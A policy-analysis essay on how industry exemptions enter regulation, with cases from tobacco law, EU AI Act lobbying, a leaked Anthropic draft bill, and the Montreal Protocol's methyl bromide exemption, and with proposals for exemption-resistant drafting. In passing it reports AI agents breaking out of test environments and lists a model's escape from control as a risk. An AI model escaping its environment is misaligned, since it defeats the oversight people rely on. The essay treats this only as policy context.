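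The 2009 law banned cigarettes with flavours such as fruit, candy and clove, but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. Congress told an FDA advisory committee to study menthol, and in 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

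Stephanie Saul reported in the New York Times (*Cigarette Bill Treats Menthol With Leniency*, 2008) that menthol was politically off limits because it made up more than a quarter of the market and was increasingly important to Philip Morris, without whose support the bill might not pass. This made Philip Morris a pivotal party in Underdal's terms. Judging by benefit alone would instead point to Lorillard, which was not pivotal but made about nine-tenths of its sales from its menthol brand, Newport. Because Lorillard opposed the law, the exemption would then look like the work of a company that fought the law publicly while privately getting a provision inserted.

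*Tobacco Industry Control of Menthol in Cigarettes and Targeting of Adolescents and Young Adults* (Kreslake et al., 2008), which also draws on the files, found that companies had studied how different menthol levels appealed to different groups and had learned that milder menthol brands attracted younger smokers. This gave the companies a reason to protect menthol, but neither study of the files traces the exemption to a request from Philip Morris or Lorillard. Saul's reporting supports the view that legislators exempted menthol to keep Philip Morris's support, but they could have done so without being asked.

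### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

AI policy analysts have no comparable archive of company files, but European law lets people request documents that officials hold. Billy Perrigo of TIME used such requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). According to the European Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting, OpenAI was concerned that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would require transparency and human oversight. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

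In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. He then toured world capitals and called for regulation. But on the same tour he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and retracted this within days.

In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that created a separate category with fewer duties, *foundation models*, instead of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category. It also said that policymakers had asked for its 2022 paper and that the act had changed a lot since then.

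The company's reply is partly convincing. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and its views may have changed. It could also consistently favour licences for a few very powerful models while denying that GPT-3 was high-risk. Still, the documents show that OpenAI had asked for lighter duties in Europe, and people who heard Altman's speeches could not have known this until TIME published the documents. This is a mild case of a company supporting regulation in public while trying to weaken it in private, because the two positions came months apart.

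### Three governments and a start-up

In November 2023, as negotiations on the AI Act neared their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first with no penalties for breaking them. Euractiv linked the French position to lobbying by Mistral, a Paris start-up that had released its first model that September. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers.

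Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the act should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. His position resembled that of the three governments, but so did those of Google and Microsoft, which had argued for years that the companies putting AI to high-risk uses should have the heaviest duties. The German developer Aleph Alpha had a similar interest, which may help explain Germany's support.

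The governments lost the main argument. The December 2023 deal put binding duties on all general-purpose models and extra duties on the most powerful. But it also exempted many open-source models from some of these duties. The open-source exemption in the Parliament's June 2023 text expressly did not cover foundation models, so the exemption grew while Mistral, whose early models were open-source, was lobbying.

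This evidence is based on timing and benefit, the two weakest kinds. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organizations had already publicly asked for lighter treatment of open-source models in July 2023. An analyst can say that Mistral wanted the change and had unusually good access to the French government, but not that the exemption came from Mistral. The company's public and private positions seem to have matched, so the case fits none of the patterns of concealment.

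### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act's duties for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The four risks that remained compulsory were cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested in a letter that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental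 rights and democracy. The final code still has four compulsory risks, but it also requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of how the code was drafted. They interviewed people involved and analysed lobbying papers. They found that model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts, while civil-society groups often had to submit questions on an online platform, where other participants voted on which ones to raise. They concluded that large technology companies had used this access to weaken the code.

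The Commission describes the process as inclusive, pointing to the independent experts and to more than 1,000 participants, who could comment on the drafts. It also has a legal argument for separate workshops, because the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model developers to help draw up the code and gives civil society and academics a supporting role. Companies complained that the drafts were too strict. In February 2025 Google's Kent Walker called the code a "step in the wrong direction", and Meta's Joel Kaplan described its requirements as unworkable.

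The investigation is good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that this access caused a particular change, because the companies were also complaining openly and the American government was attacking European technology rules in the same months. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. CCIA objected to compulsory outside evaluation, but the final code generally requires it for the most powerful models. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one already evaluated, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

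By the start of August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had opposed the drafts, refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the act. Google criticized the code but signed it five months later, perhaps because the final version met some of its objections or because it thought refusing was riskier.

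### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. The leak settles who wrote the text, but not whether Anthropic privately proposed less than it had publicly supported. The best baseline for that comparison is the company's policy proposal of June 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson said the bill represented that proposal.

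In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asked for mandatory testing, outside evaluation and public reports every six months. It left open how the government should block dangerous models, offering legislators a range of options. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the leaked text with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026.

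| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from one of three sources | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The secretary of commerce |
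| Outside evaluators | Published standards, and perhaps licences and ratings | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves | Licences for those that assess the largest developers |
| State laws | No override without a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

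The framework had listed court approval as one way to prevent abuse, so requiring it was not a retreat. But the grounds for blocking a model became narrower. Under the June options, an agency could have sought to stop a company from releasing further models because the company had skipped an evaluation or denied the evaluator enough access. Neither failure would be enough under the October draft. The three sources of risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from control) also leave out a model that dangerously speeds up AI research, which the framework had treated as a separate risk.

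#### Preemption

Critics objected most strongly to the limits on states. In reactions collected by thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the draft would remove state courts' general power to stop a company from endangering the public. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's June standard it should not have overridden state laws at all.

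Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the draft preserved state liability, child protection and whistleblower laws, and favoured the states where its wording was ambiguous. But Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also called the draft's wording on preemption "not precise enough". Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

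Preserving liability law doesn't fully answer Calvin, because damages compensate people after a disaster while a court order can prevent one. The difference mattered in practice in October, when, as thezvi notes, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

#### Blocking a dangerous model

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluator. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

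This omission may matter less than the delay caused by going to court, since the judge would consider the question only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. Cimino compared the process to emergency orders on workplace safety, for which officials also go to court, and agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Thezvi replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers but losing control of an AI system may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block the model first and argue in court afterwards.

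Critics also objected that no other federal agency could suspend a model, but the FRONTIER Act has a similar limit.

#### Harm thresholds and outside evaluators

Mother Jones pointed out that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. Cimino answered that the threshold came directly from California law, that it did not excuse companies from liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. The numbers do come from California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may step in. A high threshold is easier to defend for a duty to plan than for an emergency power, because by the time a danger of that size is imminent, it may be too late to stop it.

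Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The framework had described the same risk in June and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign them to companies at random. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on the problem.

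Critics also said the draft ignored that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Cimino replied that the draft would require companies to report such break-outs when a model gained access to outside systems, and that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Thezvi called the provision on internal use "a big improvement" over earlier rules. Bullock praised the draft for keeping evaluators in place continuously and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. Hashim said the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research were good. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

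#### Which pattern fits

Some of the evidence fits a pattern of supporting protections in public while weakening them in private. Anthropic privately proposed less than its published framework called for on the bar against state suspensions and the treatment of evaluators. Cimino promised to bring the wording on preemption closer to the framework's intentions, which concedes that the two did not match. The court's role does not fit the pattern, because Anthropic had already suggested it in public. The draft also has not removed any protection, since Congress has not passed it.

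Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. It would benefit from limits on federal power, but it also had a specific reason to fear abuse of that power. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers out of distrust of the president. Such distrust could explain why a judge must approve a suspension, but not why evaluators need no licence or why states could not suspend a model. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the totals do not show what it asked for.

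Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a stronger law, including embedded evaluators and limits on using AI to build better AI. According to a Greek account of the essay, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wanted government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out compulsory tests. He also wanted states to be "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Both positions are close to what critics of the October draft had asked for, but the essay is an outline and does not include bill text.

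Bullock called the essay very good but said he did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He notes in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that the company had supported one federal bill, which did not attempt what the essay describes. He proposed that somebody write a strong bill that does and see whether Anthropic backs it. Anthropic's response would be better evidence than the essay or the October draft, particularly if the company also disclosed the changes it asked for in private.

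### What interviews and public comments add

We know about these cases because of lawsuits, document requests or leaks, so they may not be typical. Two studies examined industry influence more systematically.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

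| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture, through the industry's status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and 17 people cannot represent the whole field. Still, the most common answer describes a kind of influence that makes a clause's origin harder to trace. Advocacy leaves drafts, letters and meeting records, but a company that persuades officials to focus on distant risks instead of present ones, or the reverse, may never need to ask for an exemption.

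When an American federal agency considers a rule or wants advice, it often invites public comments, which anyone can read. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 such requests by ten agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and unusable material, and analysed the remaining 2,664, using AI models to help extract the sources each comment cited.

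The study found that, in comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if businesses overwhelmed regulators with technical evidence.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies submit informal comments while their associations make the legal case. If so, an analyst who reads only a company's own comment may miss the most detailed argument for its position.

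The study counted citations and did not measure whether a comment changed a rule or which policy it supported. An earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Public comments also do not cover private meetings, where a company would make a request it wanted to hide. The study's findings are therefore evidence against one theory of how industry influences regulators, but they do not test whether exemptions are added through private requests.

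### An evidence log for one clause

An evidence log records what each item establishes and what it leaves open, so that readers don't mistake several weak items for proof. The log below concerns an amendment to the AI Act that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. The log relies on the documents and replies that TIME published.

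| Date | Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Commission's record of a meeting | OpenAI was worried about high-risk status for general-purpose systems | Whether anyone discussed this amendment |
| September 2022 | OpenAI's paper to officials | OpenAI recommended dropping the amendment and relying on the act's duty to label AI-generated content | Who else made the same request |
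| June 2023 | The text that the Parliament approved | The amendment was gone | Why legislators dropped it |
| June 2023 | OpenAI's reply to TIME | OpenAI confirmed that it had commented on the draft, at policymakers' request | Which officials asked, and what they wanted to know |
| Throughout | Benefit | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other developers would avoid costly duties | Which of them, if any, made the difference |

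The log shows that OpenAI asked for the deletion privately and in writing, but it allows only a tentative answer on whether the request caused the deletion. Other companies had nine months to lobby between the paper and the vote, and ChatGPT's release during that time changed the debate.

An analyst could investigate further by requesting the submissions that Google and Microsoft sent on the same amendment, comparing the Parliament's working drafts to find the month the amendment disappeared, and interviewing the staff who edited the drafts. If it disappeared soon after September 2022 and a staff member recalled using OpenAI's paper, that would be strong evidence that the paper had influence. If it was still in the drafts until the spring of 2023, when legislators created the separate category for foundation models, the new category would be the more likely explanation.

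## Writing commitments that resist later exemptions

A party that loses an argument over a duty can later ask for an exemption from it. Drafters cannot prevent that, and a legislature can always repeal its own law. But drafters can make an exemption harder to add unnoticed and make it expire on a fixed date. Some of this work has to happen before bargaining starts.

### Before the bargaining starts

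If sponsors publish a complete baseline text, including definitions and penalties, everyone knows which draft to compare later versions with. But publication also gives opponents more time to organize, and sponsors can pad the draft with demands they expect to give up. A short note under each duty on the harm it should prevent makes padding harder, because sponsors would have difficulty explaining demands they added only to trade away.

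The sponsors should also decide which provisions they will not trade away. Their list has to include the definitions, deadlines and penalties on which each protected duty depends, as well as the duty itself, because New York kept its duty to report stolen model weights but changed the definition of an incident.

Sponsors who refuse to trade can lose the whole law. In the example of the three legislators, suppose Allen and Brown publicly promise to reject any package that contains Clark's exemption. Each would gain 2 by voting for such a package, so Clark will believe them only if each would lose more than 2 by breaking the promise. Even if she believes them, she will block the clean rule, because it is worth −3 to her and no law is worth 0. The legislature then ends up with a total value of 0 instead of 5. If another part of the bundle were worth 4 to her, she would accept the clean rule.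 Sponsors should therefore use this tactic only for provisions that the other side would rather accept than have no law.

A record of who proposed each change would help with questions like the one about OpenAI's 2022 paper, where the documents show a request but not its effect. The European Parliament keeps a partial record. The member who leads work on a bill must publish meetings with lobbyists and list the outside organizations that contributed, but not the wording each one wanted. A stronger rule would make any member who submits an amendment declare whether an outsider wrote or requested it, and attach the request. This would slow drafting, and a company could still make its request in conversation and leave a friendly member to write the amendment.

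### Reservations to treaties

Articles 19 to 21 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* govern reservations. The main restraint on making a reservation is that it works in both directions. Suppose a treaty requires states to warn each other of laboratory accidents within 24 hours, and state A reserves the right to take ten days. If state B accepts, B may also take ten days to warn A, but B and state C must still warn each other within 24 hours.

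This restraint fails when a duty protects everyone at once. If the treaty requires companies to test AI models before release, B gains nothing from owing A less testing, because it still owes C the full duty and cannot test less for A alone.

Objecting does not help B much either. Unless B declares that the treaty will not apply at all between it and A, the reserved provision does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, which in many cases is almost what A wanted. In a treaty negotiated by a few states, however, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if full application by all was an essential condition of joining. Drafters of a treaty among a handful of AI powers could rely on this exception, but expressly banning reservations is safer because it avoids a dispute over what the negotiators considered essential.

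Article 18 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, permits no reservations (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2003). A state can try to get around such a ban by attaching an "interpretation" that works like a reservation, or by refusing to ratify later amendments. It can also bargain for an exemption in the treaty itself, though the other parties at least have to accept that exemption.

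### Limits to write into the text

When an exemption has an expiry date, the party that wants to keep it must justify it again at each renewal. The drawbacks are uncertainty for businesses and repeated lobbying. Legislators can also defeat the purpose by renewing a long list of exemptions in a single vote. To prevent this, drafters can require a separate decision on each exemption, based on new evidence.

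The burden of proof matters most when a regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies claim 200 exemptions a year and each claim takes an inspector 20 working days to check. Ten inspectors who each work 220 days a year can check 110 claims. The other 90 exemptions take effect unchecked if the law lets an exemption stand until the regulator disproves it, whereas the duty still applies in those cases if companies must prove their claims first. Some of those 90 claims will be valid and have to wait, so the text should also give the regulator a deadline and enough money to meet it.

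A commitment should require public notice before an exemption begins. A company can evade this requirement by claiming that the important details are trade secrets, so the commitment should still require it to give those details to the regulator.

A no-lowering clause forbids a party to reduce protection below an agreed level. The 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom has such a clause for labour and environmental standards, but it applies only to reductions that affect trade or investment between the two, so a government that weakens a rule can argue that its change had no such effect. A no-lowering clause may discourage ambitious rules, because a legislature that cannot undo a mistake will be slower to experiment. The clause works better if it lets a party replace a rule with another that protects people equally well. In an ordinary statute, it is mostly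 a warning to later legislators, because they can repeal it.

Floor preemption applies the same idea to states. The US Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. The drawbacks are that rules vary between states and that a company can challenge a stricter rule by arguing that it conflicts with the federal scheme. Drafters can limit that argument by stating in the law that courts must compare state and federal rules duty by duty, and that a stricter duty is not in itself a conflict.

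A minimum-participation clause delays duties until enough parties have joined, so that nobody has to act alone. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement was the more important condition because it kept eleven states that used hardly any of the chemicals from bringing the treaty into force. A similar clause for AI should count computing power or the most capable models instead of signatures.

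A ratification threshold can give a reluctant party a veto. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by developed countries that together produced 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which used the delay to strengthen its bargaining position. A lower threshold avoids this but exposes the first parties to more risk.

### The exemption for methyl bromide

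Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added it to the treaty, and in 1997 they agreed that developed countries would end production and imports by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They allowed an exemption for "critical uses".

American law originally set an earlier end date, 2001. In October 1998, Congress used section 764 of an omnibus spending act to postpone that date to 2005 and authorize exemptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the exemption, recounts this in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015).

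The criteria appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A government had to determine that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It could then permit new production only if:

- users had taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions;
- existing stocks could not meet the need;
- research on alternatives was under way.

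An expert panel reviewed requests against all of these criteria except market disruption, which it left to the government making the request.

American growers applied to EPA, which checked their claims and consulted the Department of Agriculture. The State Department then sent a request to the treaty's secretariat, the panel recommended an amount, and the parties decided. EPA then issued a rule for the year concerned. Each round took up to three years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, from 2004, added yearly review and required governments to submit a strategy for phasing out the exempt uses. It described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations". The United States had proposed exemptions lasting several years, but the parties postponed the question, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3*.

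The American amounts in the table come from the expert panel TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The shares are calculated against EPA's 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Approved share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 37.4% |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 31.7% |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 26.4% |
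| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 21.0% |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 16.7% |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 12.7% |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 8.1% |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 3.9% |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 2.2% |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

#### Why critics called it a loophole

In 2003 and 2004, the two years before the ban, the United States could produce and import methyl bromide up to 30% of its baseline, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. In 2005, the first year of the ban, the exemption allowed 37%. Part of that was to come from old stocks, so the comparison exaggerates the increase, but new production and imports for critical uses still came to 7,613 tonnes, only 45 tonnes below the old ceiling.

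*Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*, by the anti-pesticide group PAN North America, blamed the economic criterion. Earlier exemptions under the treaty had been for national security or medical needs, but a farmer could now argue that the alternatives cost too much. According to PAN North America, the parties also approved exemptions of 32% of the baseline for 2006, although their expert panel had supported only 27%.

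The critics' strongest argument concerned stocks. The criteria barred new production if stocks could meet the need, and American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, more than the whole exemption for 2005. In 2004, however, the parties referred to stocks "that the Party has recognized to be available", which let each government decide how much of its stock counted.

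The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued in *Bush Admin. Refuses to Stop Production or "Black Market" in Methyl Bromide* (2006) that stocks of methyl bromide could supply every farmer with a real need. It also objected that farmers without an exemption could keep buying from those stocks, and estimated that these farmers had used as much as 6 million pounds (about 2,700 tonnes) in 2005. Beyond Pesticides reports that NRDC also charged that EPA had hidden the size of the stockpile, so other countries could not insist that the United States use it first.

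EPA's partial answer was that it could not make private distributors sell to critical users, and that stocks were spread across the country while those users were increasingly concentrated in California. These are reasons to count less than the full stockpile, but they give weaker support to EPA's decision that none of it was available for 2013, when the remaining 627 tonnes exceeded that year's exemption.

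NRDC sued over the 2005 rule and lost. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether the parties' later decisions bound EPA and concluded that they were not law a federal court could enforce, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds EPA pesticide rule despite treaty* (2006) reports. ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) explains that other countries could enforce those decisions only through negotiation. A drafter who wants a court to apply an exemption's conditions should therefore put them in the treaty or the national statute rather than leave them to later meetings.

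#### Why it still shrank

The permission expired every year. Companies could not save unused allowances, and the EPA normally deducted leftover supplies from the next allocation. Growers who wanted more had to show again that they had no feasible alternative, which became harder as new alternatives appeared.

The parties' power to refuse explains only a small part of the fall. From 2005 to 2016 they approved about 88% of the total that the United States requested, while the yearly request fell by 98%. The request fell partly because EPA rejected weak applications before they reached the parties. For 2016 it turned down Florida tomato growers and the golf course superintendents' association, among others, and requested exemptions only for California strawberries and dry-cured pork. Yearly review seems to have worked mainly by making applicants and their government prepare a case that outsiders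 would examine.

Better alternatives also became available during these years, and their effect is hard to separate from the review's. TEAP warns that a smaller exemption does not prove farmers switched, because they may have used old stocks. In the United States, though, stocks had fallen to 158 tonnes by the end of 2014 and requests kept falling, which suggests that many growers found substitutes.

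The treaty has a second exemption for methyl bromide, which covers quarantine and the treatment of goods before shipment. It sets no fixed quantity and requires no yearly application to the parties. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) reports that this use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, while critical uses have fallen below 40 tonnes. Its experts estimate that available alternatives could replace 30 to 40% of quarantine and preshipment use.

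The comparison is imperfect because quarantine users have less freedom to switch. Importing countries often require fumigation, and a pest that crosses a border can do lasting damage. But if a third of the use could be replaced and hardly any has been, the lack of a yearly test is a plausible part of the explanation.

### Rules about how a bill passes

Drafters also need to look at procedure, because careful wording will not help if a legislature can override the commitment through a rider. More than forty American state constitutions have a *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill to one subject. Congress has no such general rule. In 2000 Minnesota's supreme court used the state's rule to strike a provision on construction wages from a large tax law and left the rest in force.

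Michael Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that courts should use the single subject rule against riders but not against vote trading, because a trade gives each side something it wants, while a rider may lack majority support. But courts cannot easily tell the two apart, and "subject" can be read broadly or narrowly. A safety duty and an exemption for its largest targets both concern "artificial intelligence", so the rule would not force them into separate bills.

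In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen examined how appellate judges in five states voted on challenges to ballot initiatives between 1997 and 2006. Where courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld about 83% of initiatives when their party affiliation suggested they agreed with the policy, and about 42% when it suggested they disagreed. This is good evidence that the rule gives judges room to follow their own preferences. It is less informative about ordinary bills, because initiatives go to voters, who cannot amend them.

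The US Senate's narrower *Byrd rule* applies to reconciliation bills, such as the 2025 budget bill, and lets any senator object to a provision with no budgetary effect or only an incidental one. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Supporters of a rider can respond by attaching money to it, as they did with that bill's moratorium on state AI laws, which stayed in the bill until senators removed it in a separate vote. The rule also blocks safety measures with no budgetary effect, and it does not apply to the annual defence bill.

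A right to demand separate votes is a more direct remedy. In the European Parliament, for example, a political group can ask for a split vote on parts of a text. Drafters can frustrate such a request by putting an exemption in the same sentence as the duty, so that deleting one spoils the other. Each exemption should therefore have its own numbered clause. Separate votes can also break up honest bargains, because a member who made a concession to get one provision may then see other members delete it.

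An *item veto* lets an executive reject part of a bill. Most American governors have one, usually only for spending. Congress gave the president a version in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later in *Clinton v. City of New York*. The power can remove a rider or a safeguard, depending on who holds it. In 2023 Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, extended a school-funding increase from the 2024–25 school year to 2425 by deleting two digits and a hyphen. Douglas Holtz-Eakin's *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets* (1988) compared state budgets and found no significant long-run effect from the item veto, though it mattered under some political conditions. The study measured spending and did not count riders.

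Published lobbying records help opponents find a request for an exemption in time to answer it, though they do not block it. Federal lobbyists in the United States report every quarter which bills they worked on and which chambers or agencies they contacted, but they do not have to report what change they asked for or which officials they met. A company can also use people who do not have to register because they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for it.

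In *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015), Patrick Flavin compared how closely state policies matched the opinions of richer and poorer residents, and found more equal representation in states with stricter lobbying rules. States with strict rules may differ in other ways, so the result does not prove that the rules caused the difference. His measure of strictness also combined disclosure with other restrictions on lobbyists. Requiring lobbyists to publish the wording they request would do more to expose a private insertion than requiring them to publish how much they spend.

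### Rewriting a competitor clause

A simplified version of the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks might read, "If another developer releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, the company may adjust its safeguards accordingly." The table rewrites this clause piece by piece, assuming a regulator exists to receive the evidence.

| Original | Redraft | What the change prevents |
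|---|---|---|
| "If another developer releases a comparable model" | "If an outside evaluator, chosen by the regulator and paid by the company, finds that a rival's public model gives users the same dangerous capability" | The company overestimating its rival |
| "with weaker safeguards" | "and that the rival's model permits a specific harm that one of the company's safeguards now prevents" | A general claim that the rival is careless |
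| "the company may" | "the company may, 30 days after publishing its reasons and sending the regulator the full evidence" | Changes that outsiders learn about too late |
| "adjust its safeguards accordingly" | "relax that safeguard alone, for one named model, if the evaluator finds that total expected harm will stay within 5% of a fixed starting level" | Use of the rival's lapse as a reason to weaken everything, and small increases that add up |
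| No time limit | "for no more than 90 days, after which renewal requires a new finding and new notice" | Exemptions that last because nobody revisits them |
| No way back | "When the period ends, or the evaluator reports that the rival has repaired its safeguard, the company will restore its own within 14 days or withdraw the model" | Delay in restoring protection |

Suppose a rival releases a poorly protected model and repairs it 60 days later. A lapse like this could leave the public with less protection for a year under the original clause. Under the redraft, if the evaluator needs 14 days and notice takes 30, the company can relax the safeguard on day 44 and must restore it by day 74, so the public has less protection for 30 days.

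The redraft should not apply to models whose weights the company intends to publish, because it could not keep a promise to withdraw them.

Verification is the weakest part, since even an outside evaluator may miss a rival's hidden safeguards, and nobody can yet estimate total expected harm to within 5%. Because the company bears the burden of proof, this uncertainty will often prevent it from using the clause, which is a drawback if the safeguard does little good. A company could ask for a looser limit, but it should have to explain how much additional harm it considers acceptable.

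In some emergencies, 44 days may be too long, for example if people defending a power grid urgently need help that a safeguard blocks. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the secretariat, and experts evaluate the use afterwards. An AI clause modeled on this Montreal Protocol rule could let a company relax a safeguard for up to 500 vetted users for 14 days, with notice to the regulator at the start and an outside review at the end. The cap on users matters because the review comes too late to prevent a mistake.

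### Whether stricter terms drive parties away

A company that would sign the original clause might refuse the stricter redraft. Suppose six companies would sign the original and each would provide 40 units of expected protection, for a total of 240. Each company that signs the redraft would provide 70. If two companies refuse, the other four provide 280, so the redraft still provides more protection. If three refuse, the total falls to 210, which is less than the original would provide.

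This calculation is too generous, because a company that stays out may become the careless rival that lets the others relax their safeguards. If each refusal lowers the protection from every remaining signatory by 5 units, five signatories provide 325 units and four provide 240. The redraft then still improves protection if one company refuses, but a second refusal eliminates the gain.

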